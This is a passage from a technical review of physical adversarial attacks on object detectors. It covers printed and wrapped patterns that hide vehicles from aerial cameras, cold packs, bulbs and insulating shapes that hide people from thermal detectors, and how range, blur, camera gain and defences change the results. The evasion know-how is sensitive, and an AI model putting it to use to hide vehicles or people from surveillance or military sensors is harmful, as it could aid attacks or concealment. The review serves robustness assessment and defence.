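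Outdoors, the patches produced neither effect. In the aerial frames the group shows, the detector put no false boxes on the patch and still detected the jeep, usually as some kind of truck. The patches failed with every combination of model, patch size and printing paper the group tried.

Hartnett's group then checked their own procedure for mistakes. They photographed two of the printed patches up close with a phone, and the detector reported many objects on them but none on a photograph of a white wall. The prints had therefore kept enough of the pattern to work. A patch pasted digitally into a desert image also worked, which rules out the scenery as the sole cause. But in a phone photograph of the jeep with several patches attached, the patches produced no false detections. The remaining possible causes were the size of the patch in the image and the light.

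Size is the more likely cause. The group's smaller patch was 160 pixels wide, which corresponds to a square 48 m on a side in xView images, where a pixel covers 30 cm of ground. They printed it about 40 times smaller. In one of the group's examples, shrinking a pasted patch, or the image around it, to 89.5% of its original size removed the effect completely. If a change of about 10% can defeat the patch, a 40-fold change probably would too.

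The group concluded that attacks on overhead detectors are much harder than earlier work had implied. They were comparing mostly with ground-level demonstrations, in which the camera is close and the patch fills much of the view. A patch photographed from a drone has to work even though its scale changes when it is printed and again whenever the drone climbs or descends. They also argued that an adversary can use ordinary camouflage or decoys with less effort. They did not rule out physical attacks altogether.

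Their trial is strong evidence that printing a successful digital patch isn't enough, but weaker evidence that a careful attacker would fail. The group left out the random transformations that attackers normally use to make a patch robust, except for random resizing for one patch, which didn't help. Their evaluation was also partly qualitative. They give no frame count and no detection rate for the bare jeep, so "no working frame" can't be turned into an upper limit on the success rate.

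### A whole car in patterned film

The most substantial recent trial is by Di's group, who reported it in a preprint that has not been peer reviewed. They covered a Peugeot 307 in matte film with a pattern they had optimized against YOLOv3, then photographed it from the ground and from a low rooftop. They had taken the clean photographs about a week earlier, before applying the film.

| Detector | Missed, bare car | Missed, wrapped car |
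|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5 | 3.87% | 17.00% |
| YOLOv8 | 4.66% | 10.50% |
| YOLO11 | 4.39% | 7.35% |
| RT-DETR | 0.00% | 2.50% |
| SSD | 14.10% | 12.70% |
| Faster R-CNN | 13.60% | 10.40% |

The effect shrinks with each newer YOLO version, and two detectors did slightly better on the wrapped car. The pattern can't plausibly have helped them, so the two sets of photographs must differ in difficulty by at least a few percentage points. The small increases for YOLO11 and RT-DETR are therefore hard to interpret, but the 13-point rise for YOLOv5 is probably real.

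The effect on the real car was also much smaller than the simulation predicted. On rendered images, YOLOv5's miss rate rose by about 31 points. RT-DETR's rose by 50 points on rendered images, but by only 2.5 on the real car. Tests on a small model car also overstated the effect, with RT-DETR's miss rate rising by 30 points. An assessor should be cautious about any "physical" result from a toy vehicle. Such tests don't necessarily overstate an attack's success, though. Shrestha and colleagues found no successful attack in a small test with printed decals on model vehicles.

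Di's group had made its task harder by optimizing the pattern for a different car. They had to stretch and cut it to fit the Peugeot, then enlarge artwork meant for a 1:24 scale model. The windows, wheels and lights stayed bare, and these may have been enough for the detectors to recognize the car. An adversary who optimized for the right car from the start might do better.

The part of the study closest to aerial surveillance is the least reliable. From 26 drone photographs, the group reports that detectors labelled the wrapped car a snowboard, a bottle or a cell phone, and it infers that detectors have a fundamental weakness to views from above. But it reports no drone photographs of the bare car for comparison. The detectors were trained on COCO, a collection of everyday photographs taken mostly from the ground. When Hartnett's group tried a COCO-trained detector on ordinary overhead images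 of cars, its average precision was 0.00, so the detectors in this study might have mislabelled the Peugeot even without the wrap.

FlyTrap, a different kind of demonstration described by Tom's Hardware, has had more success. A researcher opened an umbrella with a printed pattern in front of a drone that was following him, and drew the drone closer. This worked on three commercial models. It shows that a printed pattern can affect a flying camera outdoors, but the drone was tracking one nearby person, so the result is weak evidence about finding vehicles from 100 m up.

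### Printing, light and movement

These trials also allow a rough estimate of where a patch loses its effect between the computer and the camera.

Printing seems to matter less than many researchers expected. The roof patch on the street worked as well on coated paper as it did digitally, and the desert patches still worked in close-up when printed on office and matte paper. The tests with different ink palettes in the previous section suggest that loss of colour could still matter for a patch that depends on a few exact shades. Woo and Lee present their smoothness penalty as a balance between printability and strength, but they tested it only on the computer. The surrounding patch reduced objectness by 33% with no penalty, about 80% with a moderate one and 47% with a very strong one. Printing cannot explain the gain from moderate smoothing in these tests. Perhaps smoother patterns survive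 the resizing of images before detection.

The evidence on the effect of light is thin and inconsistent. In the street trial, the grey car's ratio was almost the same in sun (0.251) and shade (0.255), while the white car's was lower in shade (0.197) than in sun (0.285). Di's group found that YOLOv5 missed the wrapped car in 17.0% of daytime photographs but only 7.6% of evening ones, and suggests that dim light hides the pattern's fine detail. That is plausible, but the group reports no evening photographs of the bare car for comparison. The evening images may simply have been easier, since Faster R-CNN missed the wrapped car in 0.5% of them, far less often than it missed the bare car by day.

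Nobody filmed these trials in rain, fog or snow. Du's group, like Woo and Lee, found that training a patch on simulated weather made it less effective at reducing objectness. In Woo and Lee's tests, simulated weather alone reduced the detector's mAP from 56.22 to 34.15, so bad weather may help an adversary more than it hurts the patch.

Movement had a modest effect. The roof patch on the grey car weakened from about 0.25 to 0.343 when the car was moving, and the one on the white car barely changed. A fast drone would add more blur than a slow car. *Towards Robust Physical Adversarial Attacks on UAV Object Detection* (2025) simulated motion blur on drone images, and found that an ordinary patch succeeded 45.5% of the time and one trained to resist blur 64.7%. Both patches were pasted into the images digitally, so the results show that an attacker can plan for blur, but not how well a printed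 patch would work.

### Why the trials disagree

The results differ partly because the teams measured different things. Du's group reported average confidence, while Hartnett's group looked for frames in which the detector lost the jeep or reported false objects. A 25% fall in confidence would count as an effect in the first trial but probably as a failed attack in the second, so the weakest results in the car park are closer to the total failure in the desert than they appear.

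The measure can't account for the rest. With roof patches on the street, average confidence fell to between a fifth and a third of its normal level, and anyone looking at the footage would have seen detections disappear. The desert patches did nothing comparable. Something about the attack or the scene must have differed, and there are several candidates:

- Du's group optimized each patch at roughly the size it would have in the image. The desert patches were far too small.
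- The street and car park patches had learned from images of the same place, taken from the same height. The desert patches had learned from other datasets.
- Du's patches aimed only to lower objectness, while the desert patches mostly tried to create false objects.
- The cameras in the first trial were at fixed heights of 40 m and 60 m. The desert drone was usually twice as high or more, and sometimes changed height during a shot.

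Each of these differences favours the first trial, and no experiment has varied them one at a time. The size mismatch alone could explain the desert result, because the pasted patch tolerated little rescaling. Hartnett's group suspected this too, but did not test it directly outdoors.

The better guide of the two trials depends on the adversary. Someone who has the detector's weights and has photographed the site from the sensor's height resembles Du's group, and could plausibly hide some parked cars from an old detector. Someone who prints a patch made for another dataset resembles Hartnett's group and should expect no effect. Most real adversaries would fall between the two. The closest evidence for them is the Peugeot wrapped in a pattern made for another car and another detector, which raised missed detections by at most 13 points, mostly in views from near the ground.

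## Evading infrared detectors with heat, insulation and surface materials

A printed sheet that hides a car from a visible-light camera usually looks almost blank to a thermal camera, because all its colours are at about the same temperature. Researchers who attack thermal detectors therefore change the target's heat pattern, at first with light bulbs and later with insulation and cold packs. Several report success rates above 90%, but most of their physical tests involve pedestrians within about 15 m of the camera. A military vehicle is hotter, heats unevenly and is usually much farther away.

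### What a thermal camera measures

A surface sends the camera its own emitted radiation plus whatever it reflects from its surroundings. For an opaque surface, the total is approximately

*M* = εσ*T*⁴ + (1 − ε)σ*T*ᵣ⁴.

*M* is the power leaving each square metre, ε is the emissivity, *T* is the surface temperature in kelvin and *T*ᵣ is the temperature of the surroundings it reflects. The constant σ is 5.67 × 10⁻⁸ W/m²K⁴. The apparent temperature is the temperature at which a perfect emitter (ε = 1) would give off the same power. The results are estimates because the formula covers all wavelengths and a camera covers only one band.

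The table applies the formula to surfaces that are all at 30 °C, with typical emissivities assumed.

| Surface at 30 °C | Emissivity | Reflected surroundings | Apparent temperature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloth | 0.95 | 10 °C | 29 °C |
| Ink on cloth | 0.90 | 10 °C | 28 °C |
| Metal foil | 0.10 | 10 °C | 12 °C |
| Metal foil | 0.10 | Clear sky, −30 °C | −22 °C |

The ink differs from the cloth by about one degree. A good camera can detect that, but the pattern would be faint beside a person who is 10 or 20 degrees warmer than the background. Metallic paints have lower emissivity and would show up better, so prints do not always vanish in thermal images.

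Foil looks much colder than cloth at the same temperature, but how cold it looks depends on what it reflects. A sheet on a vehicle's roof mostly reflects the sky, while one on its side reflects the ground and nearby buildings. The same piece of foil could therefore look very different to a drone overhead and to a camera on the ground.

Fine detail is also hard to reproduce in heat. In *Fooling thermal infrared pedestrian detectors in real world using small bulbs*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2021) first optimized a patch pixel by pixel, as an attacker would for a visible-light camera. In digital tests the patch lowered the detector's average precision (AP) by 74.57%, but they abandoned it because they could not build such a grainy heat pattern. They switched to a pattern of smooth, round warm spots, which lowered AP by 64.12%.

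### From bulbs to cold patches

The warm spots came from small bulbs on a hand-held board 35 cm square. Zhu's group filmed several people indoors and outdoors, 3 to 15 m from the camera and up to 45 degrees to either side. Each person walked the same path three times, once with the bulb board, once with a blank board and once with nothing. They collected 1,853 frames for each condition and ran them through YOLOv3, an early detector that many of the visible-light studies also attacked.

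The bulb board lowered AP by 34.48% and the blank board by 14.91%, so the blank board accounts for about 43% of the effect and the bulbs added 19.57 percentage points. These are changes in AP and can't be compared directly with the success rates in later papers. This is one of the best-designed physical tests of a thermal attack because the blank board makes it possible to separate the effect of the heat pattern from that of holding up a piece of cardboard.

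Bulbs need power and are easy to see. In 2022, a team that included some of the same researchers replaced them with clothing that blocked body heat in a pattern resembling a QR code. *Physically Adversarial Infrared Patches with Learnable Shapes and Locations* (Wei, Yu and Huang, 2023) compared the two designs on the same digital images. The bulbs lowered AP from 100% to 35.88%, and the clothing lowered it to 12.30%. The clothing also wraps around the body, so it can work from more directions than a board of bulbs.

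Wei and colleagues then simplified the idea to insulating patches, optimizing only their outline and position. An insulating patch appears as a uniform dark area, so it must fool the detector through its shape rather than through colour, as a visible-light patch can. They filmed a pedestrian for about 200 frames per condition. The detector missed the pedestrian in 94.67% of frames filmed from 4 m in front. The rate fell to 83.38% at 30 degrees to the side, 77.25% at 6 m and 76.70% when the pedestrian sat down.

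Attackers who do not know the detector's internals have mostly used packs that stay warm or cold. Hu, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Infrared Blocks*, hid hot and cold packs inside clothing and photographed pedestrians from the front, side and back at 3.8 to 8.6 m. Success ranged from 40.8% to 100%, depending on distance and angle. Tiliwalidi, Hu and Shi (2024), in *Multi-View Black-Box Physical Attacks on Infrared Pedestrian Detectors Using Adversarial Infrared Grid*, used only cold packs, in a grid repeated around the body. They tested 72 combinations of distance and angle, covering all directions at 6 to 11 m, and report a success rate of 91.86% on average and 49.3% in the worst combination.

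### The 2026 designs

Hu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Thermal Topology Collapse*, looked for a single arrangement of cold patches that would work on any pedestrian. Earlier attackers usually had to fit the pattern to a particular image or pose. The team built the new pattern from blocks with curved edges, and allowed for creased clothing and sensor noise while optimizing it. It succeeded in 92.59% of physical tests at distances of 4.8 to 8.4 m. The success rate fell from 100% at the shortest distances to 85.29% at the longest.

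The 92.59% comes from at most 232 photographs. Some of the rates for individual distances do not match the number of photographs listed. For example, 96.77% is 30 out of 31, but the paper lists 33 photographs at that distance. The group apparently left some photographs out of the calculation, perhaps because the detector had trouble with them for other reasons. The average of the rates for each distance, weighted by the number of photographs, is about 95%, so the effect on the result is small.

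The longest range in these tests comes from Yong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Unleashing the Representational Power of Fourier Shapes for Attacking Infrared Object Detection*. Like Wei's team, they optimized the outline of an insulating sheet, but they described it with a Fourier series:

*F*(*t*) = Σ *c*ₖ e^(i*kt*), for *k* from −*K* to *K*.

As *t* runs from 0 to 2π, *F*(*t*) traces a closed curve. The coefficients *c*ₖ with *k* = ±1 produce an ellipse, and higher terms add finer bends. Any set of coefficients gives a single closed outline, which the attacker can improve using the gradient of the detector's score with respect to the coefficients. Earlier methods produced either scattered fragments that needed extra penalties to hold them together, or smooth outlines that the attacker could improve only by trial and error.

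A person carrying the sheet walked from 45 m to 15 m in front of the camera. The success rate depended strongly on the detector's confidence threshold:

| Distance | Threshold 0.1 | Threshold 0.3 | Threshold 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35–45 m | 10% | 92% | 100% |
| 25–35 m | 11% | 60% | 88% |
| 15–25 m | 4% | 16% | 31% |

The paper's headline success rate of "over 88%" beyond 25 m applies at a threshold of 0.5. At 0.1, the detector still found the person about 90% of the time. Yong and colleagues report results at three thresholds because they think earlier papers relied on lenient ones. In their digital tests, one earlier design succeeded about 95% of the time at a threshold of 0.8, but only 10% at 0.6.

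The attack's success rate also varied with movement. In separate daytime tests at 20 m, with a threshold of 0.5, it was 74% when the person moved, 48% when the camera shook and 44% when the camera moved. At night, with the person standing still, it was 96%. A sensor on a drone is always moving, so the results for a shaking or moving camera are probably more relevant to it.

A surface with switchable emissivity would change how strongly it radiates without changing temperature. In the 30 °C example above, reducing emissivity from 0.9 to 0.3 would lower the apparent temperature from about 28 °C to 16 °C. If the surroundings were also at 30 °C, the apparent temperature would not change, because the surface would reflect enough extra radiation to make up for what it no longer emitted. None of the attack studies described here tested such a surface against a detector. A claimed change in emissivity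 describes only the material until a test shows its effect on recognition.

The table summarizes the physical tests on people. YOLOv3 was the detector in every case.

| Attack | Distance and direction | People and images | Camera | Physical result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bulb board, Zhu and colleagues | 3–15 m, within 45° of the front | Several people, 1,853 frames per condition | HTI-301 | AP down 34.48% (blank board 14.91%) |
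| Shaped patch, Wei and colleagues | 4 and 6 m, within 30° of the front | Pedestrian, about 200 frames per condition | Not named in the text | 76.70–94.67% success |
| Hot and cold blocks, Hu and colleagues (2023) | 3.8–8.6 m, front to back | Pedestrians, number not given | FOTRIC 325+ | 40.8–100% success |
| Cold grid, Tiliwalidi and colleagues | 6–11 m, all round | Pedestrians, number not given | HIKMICRO FQ25 | 91.86% average success |
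| Universal cold patch, Hu and colleagues (2026) | 4.8–8.4 m, angles not given | 232 photographs | InfiRay XL19V2 | 92.59% success |
| Fourier shape, Yong and colleagues | 15–45 m, within 15° of the front | Several people | Not named in the text | 31–100% success at threshold 0.5 |

These six results are less independent than they look. Chengyin Hu co-wrote the block, grid and universal-patch papers, and the training images for those three papers and the bulb study all came from the same set of 1,011 images of large, nearby pedestrians. In digital tests, the newer transformer-based detector DETR was harder to fool than YOLOv3, which dates from 2018. The cold grid succeeded 80.00% of the time against YOLOv3 but only 6.06% against DETR, even though the attackers optimized it separately for each.

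### How much the pattern adds

Only the bulb study has a physical size-matched control. The other papers contain comparisons that help, but most are digital.

| Digital test | Optimized attack | Comparison | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bulb pattern (fall in AP) | 64.12% | Blank board: 29.69% | 34.4 points |
| Shaped patch (success rate) | 93.60% | Ordinary shapes and positions: 0% | 93.6 points |
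| Hot and cold blocks (success rate) | 49.2% | Random blocks: 44.6% | 4.6 points |
| Cold grid (success rate) | 80.00% | Random search: 58.56% | 21.4 points |
| Universal cold patch (success rate) | 62.42% | Random search: 55.41% | 7.0 points |

The random blocks did nearly as well as the optimized ones. Hu and colleagues (2023) tried four to ten blocks, and for each number, optimizing them gave an average advantage of only three to six points. A pedestrian who put cold packs in arbitrary places might therefore get most of the benefit. However, AP in the main setting was considerably lower with optimized blocks (39.8%) than with random ones (57.4%).

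The last two comparisons are stricter because a random search tries many patterns and keeps the best. A single random pattern would probably do worse, making the difference larger. The shaped patch has the clearest advantage, but the attackers fitted it to individual pedestrians whom the detector had found with high confidence. The result is strong evidence that shape and position can matter, but weaker evidence of how well a patch would work on someone it was not fitted to.

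The grid and the universal patch did better in physical tests than in digital ones. The universal patch's success rate rose from 62.42% to 92.59%, whereas visible-light patches usually become less effective when printed. One possible reason is that the physical tests used a few people at short range, while the digital images show many people in varied scenes. Another is that the detector was trained on images from a different camera and may have been less reliable on the new ones. A success rate should count only people whom the detector finds without the attack, but a photograph of someone wearing the patch doesn't show whether the detector would have found that person without it. To judge this, readers would need the detection rate for the same people without patches, at the same distances and with the same camera.

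One result from the physical tests of hot and cold blocks is also puzzling. At 8.6 m and 120 degrees, the paper reports a success rate of 86.4% and an AP of 100%, which would mean that the detector missed most of the pedestrians and found them all. The most likely explanation is that the attack pushed the detector's scores for pedestrians below the threshold used for the success rate but left them above those of any false alarms; AP includes low-scoring boxes, so it could remain at 100%. If this is right, an operator using a lower threshold would have detected nearly all the pedestrians.

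### Tests on vehicles, ships and aircraft

The main physical test on a vehicle in these papers is a short one by Wei and colleagues. They attached an insulating patch to the vehicle and attacked Rotated Cascade R-CNN, a detector designed for aerial images. The attack succeeded in 696 of the 750 frames (92.8%) in one video. The detector found an unpatched vehicle in the same view, so the scene itself did not cause the detector to fail.

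The test shows that a thermal patch can hide a vehicle from a detector in at least one setting. But all 750 frames come from one video, so they are closer to a single trial than to 750 separate ones. The team reports no result for a plain patch of the same size. It also doesn't state the type of vehicle, the camera or whether the engine had been running, so it is hard to apply the figure to a truck or a tank.

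Tiliwalidi and colleagues attacked vehicle detectors only digitally, using thermal images of ordinary street traffic. Their success rate averaged 50.78% across six detectors, ranging from 14.71% against DETR to 86.45% against YOLOv3. *Infrared adversarial car stickers* (2024) is more recent and comes from a team that includes several of the bulb researchers. Hu and colleagues (2026) cite it as evidence that attackers can build patterns that mislead thermal systems. An assessor concerned with vehicles should examine the paper's ranges and controls before relying on the pedestrian results.

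For ships, Wei's team describes only a digital attack, in which Edwards and Rawat (2020) changed the pixels of thermal images. None of the studies here measured an infrared attack on an aircraft. The pedestrian tests would be a particularly poor guide to aircraft, because an aircraft's engines and exhaust are far hotter than a person and air flowing over its skin would quickly warm or cool a patch.

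### Engine heat, sunlight and drift

A clothed person is a convenient target for thermal attacks because body heat is steady and fairly even, whereas a vehicle's heat pattern depends on its recent use. After a drive, the engine cover, exhaust and wheels or tracks are hot, while much of the body may be close to air temperature. A vehicle that has been parked all night may have no hot parts. An attacker who optimizes a patch for one of these states has no reason to expect it to work in the other.

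Sunlight adds heat that pedestrian tests barely address. A resting person gives off roughly 100 W over about 1.8 m² of skin, or 55 W per square metre. Strong midday sun delivers up to about 1,000 W per square metre, and dark paint absorbs most of it. A cold pack on a sunlit roof would have to absorb many times more heat than one under a shirt.

The cooler packs in these studies held about 24 °C for 4 to 10 hours, and the hot packs held about 53 °C for 6 hours. A 24 °C pack looks dark against a warm body, but on a vehicle that has cooled to 10 °C overnight it would look bright and might draw attention to the vehicle.

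The effect of insulation also changes over the day. Insulation has little mass, so its outer surface can heat quickly in the sun and cool quickly after dark, while steel armour changes temperature slowly. A patch that appears darker than the vehicle at night could therefore match it briefly after sunrise and then appear brighter. Vehicles and their backgrounds also pass through the same temperature, often twice a day, and a detector may perform poorly at those times even without an attack.

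The studies report how long the packs hold their temperature, but not how success changes as that temperature drifts. Digital tests of patch brightness give a rough idea. The cold grid succeeded 80.00% of the time when it was black, 27.78% when its grey level was close to a pedestrian's, and 56.67% when it was white. Success for the hot and cold blocks similarly fell from 73.89% to 28.09% as their brightness approached the body's. The universal patch was less sensitive, with success between 51.59% and 62.42% at every level tested. For the first two designs at least, a patch drifting from cold to warm would be much less effective for part of that time.

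#### Mid-wave and long-wave sensors

Thermal cameras work mainly in two bands, mid-wave (about 3 to 5 micrometres) and long-wave (about 8 to 14 micrometres). Inexpensive handheld cameras are usually long-wave, while military systems use both. The same temperature difference produces a larger relative change in radiation in the mid-wave band. By Planck's law, a perfect emitter at 310 K gives off 47% more radiation than one at 300 K at a wavelength of 4 micrometres, but only 17% more at 10 micrometres.

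The difference is much larger for hot engine parts. An exhaust at 700 K (427 °C) radiates about 950 times as much as a surface at 300 K in the middle of the mid-wave band, and about 18 times as much at 10 micrometres. A patch on a vehicle's side may therefore do little to hide the vehicle from a mid-wave sensor if the exhaust is in view. Mid-wave cameras also pick up more reflected sunlight, so a shiny surface that looks cold in a long-wave image could glint in a mid-wave one.

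Emissivity varies with wavelength, so a coating that appears dark to a long-wave infrared camera may not appear dark to a mid-wave one.

### What the camera does to the pattern

A detector usually receives an image with 256 grey levels, not a map of temperatures. Most thermal cameras measure a much finer range and use automatic gain control to fit the scene into those levels. In its simplest form, the camera sets

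grey level = 255 × (*T* − *T*min) ÷ (*T*max − *T*min),

where *T*min and *T*max are the coldest and hottest apparent temperatures in view.

If a patch is 8 °C colder than the vehicle and the scene runs from 10 to 35 °C, the patch differs from the vehicle by about 82 grey levels. If an exhaust at 210 °C then comes into view, the range grows from 25 to 200 degrees and the difference shrinks to about 10 levels. The pattern almost disappears, although the patch itself has not changed. The rest of the vehicle also loses contrast, so the detector may do worse for reasons unrelated to the attack.

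Many cameras avoid this by ignoring the most extreme pixels, which leaves the exhaust as a white blob and preserves contrast elsewhere. Others give more grey levels to temperatures that cover a large part of the image, which could strengthen a pattern on a nearby vehicle and weaken the same pattern on a distant one. An operator can reverse the display so that hot objects appear black, which would turn a cold patch white unless the detector receives the image before that step.

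Infrared cameras regularly calibrate themselves to correct for small differences between their pixels, often by closing a shutter and recording a uniform surface. Some estimate the correction from the scene instead, and these may treat a pattern that stays in the same place in the image as a sensor fault and gradually remove it. This is most likely when a stationary camera views a parked vehicle, while the motion of an aircraft or drone should largely prevent it.

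Cameras that report temperatures may also correct for distance. Zhu and colleagues found that their camera gave the same reading for a bulb at different distances, and their simulation assumed that the bulb's brightness would not change with distance. This assumption is reasonable over a few metres. Over kilometres, air absorbs part of the infrared signal and adds radiation of its own, and a warm spot smaller than a pixel blends with its surroundings. The next section covers range, including a study of military vehicles at 1,000 to 5,000 m.

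The physical tests provide little evidence about any of these effects. Tiliwalidi and colleagues report trying several cameras and conclude that their attack does not depend on the camera model, but they give no results for each camera. The papers also don't compare gain settings. An assessor who knows that the sensor uses a different gain method should assume that the true rates could be higher or lower than the published ones.

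### Defences

The best-tested defence is adversarial training, as with radar. Each group retrained the detector and measured its attack again on the computer.

| Attack | Success, no defence | Success after adversarial training | Success with other defences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shaped patch, Wei and colleagues | 93.6% | 64.6% | 85.6% with smoothing, 78.8% with added noise |
| Hot and cold blocks, Hu and colleagues (2023) | 49.2% | 14.9% | Not tested |
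| Cold grid, Tiliwalidi and colleagues | 80.0% | 22.4% | 31.6% with image repair |
| Universal cold patch, Hu and colleagues (2026) | 86.2% | 28.2% | 66.1% with image repair |

Training cut the successes of the three attacks with hot or cold packs by about two thirds or more. It had little effect on accuracy on ordinary images. AP fell from 90.7% to 90.0% for the detector trained against the grid and rose slightly for the one trained against the blocks.

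An attacker who knows about the defence can recover some of the loss. When Hu's 2026 group re-optimized the universal patch against the trained detector, success rose from 28.2% to 36.9%, still less than half the original rate. A bigger gap in the evidence is that each group trained and tested on its own kind of patch. On radar images, a network trained against one type of attack became weaker against another, and the same could happen here if an adversary switched from cold packs to foil.

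Image repair fills the patched area with plausible pixels. Both groups gave the repair software the patch's location, which a real defender would first have to find, so their figures are optimistic. Even so, repair helped much less against the universal patch than against the grid, although the two tests used different images. Smoothing is weak because a thermal patch is already a large, even area that blurring hardly changes.

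Lowering the confidence threshold requires no retraining, and the Fourier results suggest that it can be more effective than any defence in the table. At 25 to 35 m, reducing the threshold from 0.5 to 0.1 cut the attack's success rate from 88% to 11%. At 0.3 the attack succeeded 60% of the time, so a moderate reduction would recover only some of the missed detections. Yong and colleagues don't report how many false alarms a threshold of 0.1 would cause, and it may be unusable in a cluttered scene. A second sensor could help to reject those false alarms, although some attackers have designed patches for visible and infrared cameras together.

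## How range, resolution and viewing angle change the result

A patch tested 40 m from a camera may look quite different to a sensor 4 km away, but with a long enough lens, the distant sensor could have the sharper view. A better comparison than distance alone uses the number of pixels the patch and the vehicle cover, the viewing angle, and the amount of blur.

### Pixels on the patch

For a camera looking straight down, the ground sample distance *g* is

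*g* = *d* ÷ *f*,

where *d* is the distance to the target and *f* is the focal length expressed in pixels. A patch with sides of *s* metres spans *s* ÷ *g* pixels. The simulated camera that Shrestha and colleagues used has a focal length of about 711 pixels, so from 40 m one pixel covers 0.056 m.

| Ground sample distance | Pixels across a 2 m patch | Pixels in the whole patch | Shortest repeating pattern that survives |
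|---|---|---|---|
| 0.056 m | 36 | about 1,280 | 0.11 m |
| 0.15 m | 13 | about 180 | 0.30 m |
| 0.30 m | 7 | about 44 | 0.60 m |
| 0.50 m | 4 | 16 | 1.00 m |

The last column follows from a limit on sampling. A repeating pattern needs at least two pixels per cycle, one for the light part and one for the dark. The camera blends anything finer into an average colour or turns it into a false, coarser pattern. At 0.056 m per pixel, the image can show stripes 6 cm wide, but at 0.50 m per pixel it reduces the patch to a grid of 16 coloured squares.

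A printed file with more pixels doesn't help. If the file is *R* pixels across, the number that fall within the width of one image pixel is

ρ = *Rg* ÷ *s*.

Shrestha's group designed a decal 256 pixels across and 2 m wide. At a resolution of 0.056 m, ρ is about 7, so the camera averages roughly 50 of the decal's file pixels into one. Doubling *R* only quadruples that number. Hartnett and colleagues saved their patches at 900 dots per inch for printing, but a 1.2 m print spans only four pixels at 0.30 m, the resolution of the satellite images used to optimize some of the patches.

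A larger print covers more pixels, but the roof limits its size. The pattern also has to appear at about the scale it was designed for. The large aircraft patch that Adhikari and colleagues tested lost half its advantage over noise when they shrank it.

A sensor can still be vulnerable at coarse resolution, because the vehicle loses detail along with the adversarial patch. A 5 m car spans about 17 pixels at 0.30 m per pixel and 10 at 0.50 m, which leaves the detector less information. Simple patterns, such as the plain squares that Guo's group pasted onto aircraft, can still show up in images too coarse to resolve a finely patterned patch.

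An assessor should count pixels in the image that reaches the model, since many systems shrink the camera's image first. Woo and Lee, for example, resize their images to 256 × 256 pixels. If a system reduces a frame from 1,920 pixels wide to 640, a patch 36 pixels wide shrinks to 12.

### Slanted views

A flat patch on a roof looks shorter as the sensor moves away from directly overhead. Its apparent length is its true length multiplied by cos θ, where θ is the nadir angle, measured from straight down. The patch looks half as long at 60 degrees and about a third as long at 70.

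If the aircraft stays at height *h*, the distance to the target also grows, to *h* ÷ cos θ. The patch therefore covers approximately

width = (*sf* ÷ *h*) cos θ, length = (*sf* ÷ *h*) cos² θ

in pixels. From a height of 40 m, the 2 m decal shrinks from 36 × 36 pixels directly below the camera to 18 × 9 at 60 degrees, an eighth of the area.

As the nadir angle θ increases, the apparent height of an upright surface grows in proportion to sin θ, while the apparent length of a flat roof patch shrinks in proportion to cos θ. A sensor 1 km up and 5 km from the target has a nadir angle of about 78 degrees. In its image, a roof patch appears at a fifth of its length and a side panel at almost full height. An overhead test of a roof patch is therefore poor evidence of how the patch would perform against a sensor that views it from the side at a distance.

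### Blur, movement and compression

Two images can have the same ground sample distance and still differ in detail because of blur. Blurs from independent causes combine roughly as

*b* = √(*b*²lens + *b*²air + *b*²motion),

with each term measured in metres at the target. When *b* is larger than *g*, blur limits the detail more than pixel size does.

Turbulent air adds a blur of about *d*λ ÷ *r*₀, where *d* is the distance the light travels, λ is its wavelength and *r*₀, the Fried parameter, is a length that is larger in calmer air. With an assumed *r*₀ of 2.5 cm, visible light blurs by 2 mm over 100 m and by 10 cm over 5 km. The difference between the two distances is usually greater in practice, because *r*₀ gets smaller over a longer path.

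Haze reduces contrast from *C*₀ to

*C* = *C*₀e^(−β*d*), where β ≈ 3.9 ÷ visibility.

At 20 km visibility, a pattern keeps about 99% of its contrast at 60 m but only 38% at 5 km. Trials at tens of metres in clear weather therefore barely test how the atmosphere affects a long-range sensor.

Woo and Lee come closest to measuring the effect of weather and light, by adding simulated rain, snow, fog and lighting changes to their digital images. Their optimized roof patch reduced objectness by 64.09% under these conditions, compared with 72.59% without them. The reduction from a random patch rose from 29.06% to 34.75%. The optimized patch's lead therefore shrank by about a third, from 43.5 to 29.3 percentage points.

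Movement smears the image by *vt* ÷ *g* pixels, where *v* is the target's speed across the view, *t* is the exposure time and *g* is the width each pixel covers at the target. A car moving at 15 m/s travels 3 cm in 1/500 of a second, or about half a pixel if each pixel covers 0.056 m. In 1/50 of a second it travels 30 cm, more than five pixels. The smear from camera shake grows with distance, because a camera turning at ω radians per second shifts the view by ω*td* metres at a target *d* metres away. At 0.005 radians per second, a 1/50-second exposure would smear the scene by 4 mm at 40 m and 40 cm at 4 km.

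Common video compression formats store colour at half the resolution of brightness in each direction. A patch 36 pixels wide therefore keeps 18 colour samples across, and one 7 pixels wide keeps three or four. This should weaken a colourful pattern more than a black-and-white one. None of the overhead trials described here varied compression by itself, so the size of the effect is unknown.

### One decal against 13 conditions

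Shrestha and colleagues designed the decal around these limits. They optimized it for a ground sample distance of 0.056 m and removed detail too fine for the camera to resolve. They made one version with colours measured from their printer and another with an idealized colour set, keeping all other settings the same.

The group tested both versions in a computer-rendered city. It optimized them on seven vehicles and scored them on three others, a box truck and two pickups. The tests used 11 models: four detectors, six segmentation models with fixed object types, and CLIPSeg, which segments whatever a text prompt describes. The group ran CLIPSeg with three prompts, making 13 test conditions in all. A segmentation model counts as missing a vehicle when the overlap between its labelled region and the true one falls below 0.50.

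The control is an ordinary printed design of the same size. The table shows results from one optimization run. Net rates may differ from the subtraction by 0.1 because of rounding.

| Model | Success, printer colours | Control | Net, printer colours | Net, idealized colours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Segmentation** | | | | |
| DeepLabv3-R101 | 76.8% | 17.3% | 59.6 points | 49.4 points |
| FCN-R50 | 19.3% | 1.2% | 18.1 | 17.5 |
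| SegFormer-B0 | 12.7% | 0.1% | 12.7 | 10.0 |
| UPerNet-ConvNeXt-T | 5.8% | 1.0% | 4.8 | 3.6 |
| UPerNet-Swin-T | 3.9% | 0.3% | 3.6 | 3.4 |
| SegFormer-B2 | 1.7% | 0.0% | 1.7 | 1.3 |
| CLIPSeg, "a car" | 43.3% | 32.6% | 10.6 | 23.5 |
| CLIPSeg, "a parked car" | 42.1% | 37.0% | 5.1 | 17.5 |
| **Detection** | | | | |
| RetinaNet | 5.1% | 3.4% | 1.7 | 1.9 |
| Faster R-CNN | 2.9% | 1.1% | 1.8 | 2.1 |
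| FCOS | 5.3% | 4.9% | 0.4 | 1.9 |
| YOLOv8n | 4.1% | 3.7% | 0.5 | 2.6 |

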